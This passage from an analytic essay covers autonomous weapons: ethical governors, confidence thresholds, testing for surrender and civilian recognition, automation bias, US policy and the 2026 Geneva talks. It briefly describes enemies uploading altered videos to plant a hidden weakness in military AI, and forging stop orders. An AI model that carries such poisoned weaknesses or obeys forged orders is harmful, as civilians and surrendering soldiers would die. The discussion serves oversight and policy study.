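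The current design of the digital emblem identifies computer systems by their internet domain names, which a tent or a stretcher party does not have. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that a later version might use a chip attached to a physical object. For now, an army cannot rely on it to make its autonomous weapons spare anyone.

### A rule check before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that machines could be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, has proposed an "ethical governor", separate software that checks each of the weapon's proposed attacks against a set of rules and blocks any that break one. Musandu, a critic of the design, says Arkin himself calls it a "bottleneck".

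Suppose the recognition software passes the governor a record with four entries: the person is a soldier, he is not surrendering, the nearest hospital is 900 metres away, and permission to attack is still valid. The governor allows the attack because no rule forbids it. If the soldier is surrendering by holding up his one good arm and the software has failed to recognise this, the governor will approve an attack on a protected person even though it applies its rules correctly.

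If 50 soldiers surrender, a detector that recognises 80% of them will identify 40 and miss ten. A governor that blocks every attack on soldiers identified as surrendering will protect those 40 but still let the weapon attack the other ten.

The designer must also decide what the weapon does when information is missing. If a rule blocks attacks only on people recorded as "surrendering", it will allow an attack on someone recorded as "unknown". Requiring a record of "not surrendering" before any attack prevents this. Musandu's alternative to the governor takes this stricter approach, keeping the weapon locked until the software has verified every condition for an attack. Musandu would also let the weapon use what it learns on its own to restrain attacks, but not to start them. This is a sensible precaution, because a mistaken lesson could then stop the army from attacking a target but could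 not by itself cause an attack.

Musandu's main objections are that a governor slows the weapon and may block many lawful attacks. The delay seems unimportant, since a computer can check a few simple rules in a fraction of a second. Blocking lawful attacks is a real military disadvantage, and an enemy who learns the rules can increase it. If the governor forbids all attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, enemy gunners have a reason to set up 150 metres from one.

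A governor is most useful for rules whose inputs are reliable. It can use a clock to determine whether the weapon's permission has expired, and an authentication check to determine whether a stop order is valid. But to determine whether a man is surrendering, it has to rely on a detector's classification of a few pixels. The same governor can therefore enforce stop orders very well and still do a poor job of protecting people who surrender.

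### Withholding judgement

Software does not have to classify everyone as either a target or a protected person. It can also withhold judgement when its score is neither high nor low, and keep watching or refer the case to someone. Suppose a weapon encounters 900 soldiers who are still fighting and 100 who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Its software scores how likely each one is to be still fighting:

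| Score | Still fighting | Surrendering or badly wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 600 | 3 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 200 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 70 | 30 |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 55 |

If the weapon attacks everyone with a score above 0.5, it attacks 870 soldiers who are still fighting and 45 people who are protected. Withholding judgement on scores below 0.9 reduces the wrongful attacks to 15 but gives up 70 lawful targets, a little over two for each wrongful attack avoided. Avoiding each further wrongful attack tends to mean giving up more lawful targets. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the wrongful attacks to three but gives up another 200 lawful targets, about 17 for each additional wrongful attack avoided.

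Referring uncertain cases to a person recovers many of the lost targets. Of the 312 soldiers who score between 0.5 and 0.99, 270 are still fighting. If an operator correctly judges 90% of those still fighting and 90% of the others, the weapon will attack 843 lawful targets in total and about seven protected people. That is much better than attacking everyone who scores above 0.5, but the operator has to examine nearly a third of all the soldiers the weapon encounters. Without a radio link, the weapon can only watch for longer or leave, so withholding judgement does little more than raising the firing threshold would.

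The method also depends on the software giving uncertain scores to difficult cases. A detector trained without examples of surrender may give a man with raised hands a score of 0.995, because he is plainly a soldier. An enemy can exploit the method by deliberately creating doubt, for example by having every soldier carry a white cloth.

### What a test would have to include

An army can find out how well any of these remedies works only by testing the weapon on the cases that matter. A test of surrender and civilian recognition would need video of at least the following:

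| Person in the video | Correct response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier with one arm raised because the other is broken | Hold fire | The gesture is not the standard one |
| Soldier who raises his hands, then grabs a rifle and fires | Hold fire until he reaches for the rifle | The correct response changes during the video |
| Unconscious soldier | Hold fire | He looks like a soldier lying in ambush |
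| Healthy soldier lying in ambush | Attack permitted | He is as warm and still as a wounded man |
| Medics carrying a stretcher | Hold fire | They wear uniforms and carry a long object |
| Soldier waving a white cloth at night | Hold fire | The cloth may not show up on thermal video |
| Farmer carrying a hoe | Hold fire | The hoe looks like a rifle |

The test must include soldiers who are still fighting, because a weapon that never fires would pass any test that showed only protected people. It must also repeat each case in different weather, from different heights and with both daylight and thermal cameras. *A next generation protective emblem* recommends similar variety in training data, including different landscapes, camouflage and camera resolutions.

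Suitable video is hard to get, so the paper suggests using internet videos, films, computer games and artificial footage of situations that no real footage covers. But actors may raise their hands more clearly than frightened men do, artificial footage shows only what its makers thought of, and military units choose which of their own videos to publish. An enemy could also upload altered videos, hoping that an army will train its AI on them and give it a hidden weakness. Testers therefore need footage that the developers have never used, taken from separate events.

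### The rule of three

A weapon that passes every trial may still fail in the field. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

A weapon with a 1% failure rate has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing all of 300 trials. So if a weapon passes all 300, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the weapon fails once, the testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

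A 1% limit on the failure rate can still allow many deaths. If an army's weapons encounter 10,000 surrendering soldiers during a war, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 wrongful attacks.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred clips cut from ten videos, each showing one actor in one field, are closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The result applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Six kinds of behaviour, four kinds of weather, two cameras and three heights make 144 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take 43,200 trials.

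Testing stop orders is much easier, because a computer can send three million genuine orders to a weapon on a test bench under varied conditions. If the weapon obeys them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in a million for those conditions. But the rule holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of what the weapon will encounter, and an enemy does not choose forged orders at random. A flaw in the authentication software could let every forged order through even after the weapon has passed millions of tests. Faked surrenders raise the same problem, since enemy soldiers will repeat whichever trick works. The army therefore also needs testers who try to fool the weapon with forged orders and faked surrenders.

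### What militaries publish about such tests

As of 2026, armed forces appear to publish very little about whether their software recognises surrender or civilians. The American results that became public in 2024 compared how well Project Maven and human analysts identified objects. Accounts of the South Korean sentry guns mention surrender recognition but not the number of trials or failures, so nobody can use these accounts to apply the rule of three to those guns.

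American policy requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. Besides its pass/fail test, Just Security's article on protected emblems proposes that commanders confirm before each deployment that someone has tested the software against local conditions and the humanitarian organisations working there. It also recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting software, including software that only advises people, played a part in harming civilians.

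Militaries have a legitimate reason to keep some test results secret. If an army reported that its weapon fails to detect rifles in heavy snow, the enemy would know when to attack. But the army could publish how many surrender trials it ran, how many the weapon failed and roughly what conditions the trials covered, without revealing the exact circumstances in which the weapon failed. It could show the full results to a small group of outside inspectors with security clearance.

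## Rules of engagement, human approval and regulation

Test results can show a commander what a weapon does badly, but someone still has to turn them into rules of engagement, the orders given to the people who use it. These rules may be stricter than the law of war, for example because a government does not want to provoke a neighbour, but they cannot permit attacks that the law forbids.

### What the rules contain

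American ground troops carried their rules of engagement on a card during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The card required positive identification before an attack, defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier without that certainty had to ask the next higher commander. The card also forbade attacks on anyone who had surrendered or was out of the fight because of sickness or wounds.

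The standing American rules on self-defence allow soldiers to respond to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or people they protect, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. But once a commander with the necessary authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack anyone they identify as a member of it, without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent.

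Under the self-defence rules, a man with raised hands is safe because he is doing nothing hostile. After that declaration, an enemy soldier with raised hands is safe only if somebody recognises that he is surrendering.

When time allows, the rules usually call for escalation: shout a warning, show a weapon, block the person's way, fire a warning shot, and only then shoot to kill. They also specify who may approve which actions. In 2003, an air strike that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians reportedly needed the defense secretary's approval.

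### Turning a rule into checks

Suppose an armed robot guards a bridge under this invented rule: "Between 22:00 and 05:00, fire on anyone within 200 metres who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, after a warning if time permits. Use only reasonable force. Do not fire on anyone who has surrendered." An engineer could translate most of it:

| Words in the rule | A check the robot could run | What the check leaves out |
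|---|---|---|
| Between 22:00 and 05:00 | Read the clock | Almost nothing |
| Within 200 metres | Measure the distance | Almost nothing |
| Hostile act | Detect gunfire and locate its source | Whether the person is shooting at the bridge guards or at a thief |
| Hostile intent | Detect a vehicle approaching at over 50 km/h that does not slow down | Why the driver is speeding |
| Warning if time permits | Play a recording if the vehicle is more than five seconds away | Whether the driver heard and understood it |
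| Has surrendered | Detect raised hands and no weapon | Every other way of surrendering |
| Reasonable force | None | Everything |

A car at 60 km/h covers 200 metres in 12 seconds. The driver may be a suicide bomber, a man taking his wife to hospital, or someone whose radio is too loud for him to hear the warning. The robot would record the same measurements for all three cars, because speed is evidence of intent but not proof. Human sentries have the same difficulty, and in Iraq some shot families at checkpoints. But a human sentry might hesitate on noticing a child in the front seat, while the robot would do so only if an engineer had anticipated that situation.

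"Reasonable" is hard to translate for another reason. Whether an action is reasonable depends on what a careful person would do in the same position, given what is at stake and what else could be done, so a better sensor could not detect it. Shooting at the speeding car may be reasonable if 50 soldiers are asleep behind the bridge, but not if the bridge is empty or the robot could lower a barrier. An engineer can set numbers for each situation they foresee, but a court could still find those numbers unreasonable.

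An army can avoid both words by writing a narrower rule, such as one that lets the robot fire only at people who are shooting at it. This resembles Wood's proposal for places where fighters wear no uniform, but the robot would not fire at the suicide bomber. The army can instead keep the broader rule and have a person apply the difficult words.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290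 people on the airliner.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit what they see to that expectation. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. One operator had detected a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

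According to a later explanation, the display was partly to blame. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American jet that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

The crew followed the escalation steps, but they sent many of their radio warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The airliner did not reply to the rest, perhaps because its pilots did not realise that the warnings were for them.

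Supporters of autonomy can fairly cite this case, since a simple program that checked altitude and transponder code would probably have spared the airliner. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are evidence against autonomy, because the computer applied too broad a category and the crews trusted it. Human approval removes some errors and adds others, so it improves the result only if people catch more of the machine's mistakes than they make themselves.

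### Experiments on deference to machines

Psychologists have measured how often people catch such mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

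A more recent experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), tested a task closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, classified it from memory, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the online version. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to little more than half.

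These participants were not trained operators, and the task was so hard that taking advice was sensible. If an adviser is right 95% of the time and a person only 70%, deferring usually improves the result. But the participants had no way to tell that this adviser was useless. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-trust it when identifying aircraft. The effect levelled off among people who knew more, so training may help.

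### What makes approval real

If operators followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would approve about two-thirds of the attacks that a system wrongly recommended.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on decision-support systems, argues that legal judgement requires training, information, time and suitable procedures. If a proper check takes four minutes, one operator can make 15 an hour, so an army whose software recommends 60 targets an hour needs four operators or must let some targets wait. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's list were far too short for anyone to re-examine the intelligence.

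The operator also needs information that does not come from the software. A label reading "soldier, 0.97" beside a cropped picture encourages the operator to agree. Operators are much more likely to notice raised hands if they watch the uncropped video and classify the person before the software's label appears. This takes longer, and it doesn't help if the video is too poor to show hands.

Operators must also be free to refuse targets. An operator who has to justify each refusal in writing, but can approve with one click, will approve too many. A low refusal rate may be a sign of this, but it could also mean that the software is good. A commander can find out by occasionally planting false targets in exercises. If the operator approves 40 of 50 planted errors, the approval step is a weak safeguard.

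The ICRC recommends training on automation bias, a real ability to challenge the software's output, and reviews after attacks. Armies often reply that war does not leave time for all this. Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army cannot use time pressure to excuse skipped checks if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. This argument seems right when the target is a building that has stood for ten years, but it has less force when enemy missiles are already in the air.

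### When nobody can approve in time

Sparrow pointed out that human approval solves the problem of recognising surrender only while the weapon has a working link to its operator and the operator has time to respond. Armies want autonomy largely for situations that lack one of these.

Missile defence leaves the least time for human approval, but its targets cannot surrender. A missile flying at 680 metres a second reaches a ship 20 kilometres away in about 29 seconds. A drone that hunts soldiers behind enemy jamming is the difficult case, because the soldiers can surrender without any human seeing it.

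Under Ukraine's reported policy, drones may not make the final decision to attack a person without human involvement, but a pilot can select a target and let software steer the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. A drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the targeted soldier drops his rifle after five seconds, nobody can call off the attack during the remaining 15. As with Sparrow's torpedo, a person checks the target before committing the weapon, but the drone is unsupervised for far less time.

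The policy is therefore a real safeguard, but it is hard to enforce. Nearly the same drone and software could also search for targets without a human, as the drones in the reported "Terminator mode" test did. Outsiders cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target.

### American policy in 2026

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text contains several more specific requirements:

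- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Operators must have controls they can readily understand, information about the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack, and minimise the chance that unauthorised people will take control of it.
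- A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link must not select new targets by itself.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

These requirements cover stop orders much better than surrender. They address duration, deactivation and hijacking, but surrender falls only under the general duty to obey the law of war. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, which could change any of these requirements.

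In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for much faster adoption. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. The memo did not repeal the directive or change the law of war, but it made the Pentagon's own policies more important, because under those terms suppliers could not impose stricter limits.

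Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models, refused to drop two limits on their use, one of which barred fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a company could not restrict lawful military uses. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

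The dispute was mainly about who sets the limit. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how a country fights, though the supplier may know more about how its model fails. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends largely on a directive that the department can rewrite.

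### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also regulates mines. On 21 November 2026 its members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

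The experts will not start from nothing. Their group had already agreed a set of elements for an instrument on 4 September. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how such a text might treat the three signals:

| Signal | Provision in the draft of December 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | None by name; weapons may be used only in accordance with the law of war | No duty to build in or test recognition of surrender |
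| Civilian status | A ban on attacking civilians; limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | No standard for how well software must recognise civilians |
| An order to stop | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism | No requirement to authenticate orders |

The words "and/or" mean that a weapon with a timer but no radio receiver could satisfy the provision on deactivation. An officer who noticed a mistake would have no way to stop such a weapon. The verb "should" also makes the provision weaker than the draft's prohibitions.

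UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts between this one and the final report, so the agreed wording differs from the wording here. Austria complained that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

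The agreed text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls it a mixed success. Under this wording, a distant sensor could become part of a weapon just because it can feed data into an attack, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality as well.

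Another part of the definition resembles Sparrow's distinction between a tight and a long leash. In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguishes between a specific formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. Sending a weapon to hunt within such a class does not exclude it from the definition. A torpedo fired at a ship the firing crew has observed would probably fall outside the definition, while an underwater vehicle hunting any warship would fall within it.

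### A ban or the existing law

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile represents people. It would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles. The paper's example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that carried soldiers temporarily but is carrying passengers again when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this limit on targets, but states had removed it by July 2026.

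Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. It goes further than the ICRC on decision-support systems, calling for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt set out the legal argument against a ban in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of a weapon. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians may still be lawful to use in a desert or at sea where there are none,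 so a ban would also prohibit lawful uses. Wood adds that a ban could force an attacker to use a bomb that kills more people.

The ICRC's best reply is that armies could in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully but overwhelmingly did not, and that a clear ban is easier to follow than a new judgement for each attack. The ICRC also expects that weapons built for battle would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Opponents can answer that bans are least likely to bind the states that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and five European states that border Russia have recently left it.

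A ban would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a drone that attacks tanks into one that attacks people. But case-by-case review is hard to verify too, because it relies on armies to judge their own secret test results.

For weapons aimed at people, the ICRC has the better argument at present. Case-by-case review works only if the reviewer knows how often the weapon fails to recognise surrender, wounds and civilian status, and no army has published such figures. Schmitt and Wood have a stronger case for weapons aimed at missiles or unmanned machines. Crewed tanks fall in between, since their crews can surrender, but the ICRC's proposal would allow autonomous attacks on them.

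### Who answers for an error

Suppose an autonomous drone kills a surrendering soldier because its software did not recognise the surrender. As Pacholska argues, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. An officer who believed a sound report that the drone recognised 99% of surrenders may not have met any of these requirements.

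Human Rights Watch called this an accountability gap in *Mind the Gap* (2015). It added that victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer because American law often shields military contractors. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability requires people to have meaningful control over the weapon.

Schmitt replies that a person always decides to build, program and use the weapon. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and so is a commander who uses it knowing that it cannot comply with the law. This would allow the worst cases to be punished but not honest mistakes, which the law also leaves unpunished when soldiers make them. For example, nobody aboard the USS Vincennes faced a court martial after the ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay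 the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

But investigators could question the Vincennes crew and compare their answers with the Aegis recordings, which is how the public learned that the data had been right. An autonomous weapon may leave no recording, and investigators may be unable to tell from its software why it fired. The July 2026 draft required such weapons to be traceable and explainable. For surrender, that would have to mean at least saving the video, the detector's scores and every order received, preferably away from the drone if it destroys itself when it strikes.

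Another remedy, which Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016), is to make states pay for serious harm that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody committed a crime. The dead soldier's family would not need to prove what an officer knew, and the army would have a financial reason to improve the software. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of using the weapon. States have also shown little willingness to accept such liability, so for now a family may have to rely on a voluntary payment like the one made eight years after the Vincennes shooting.
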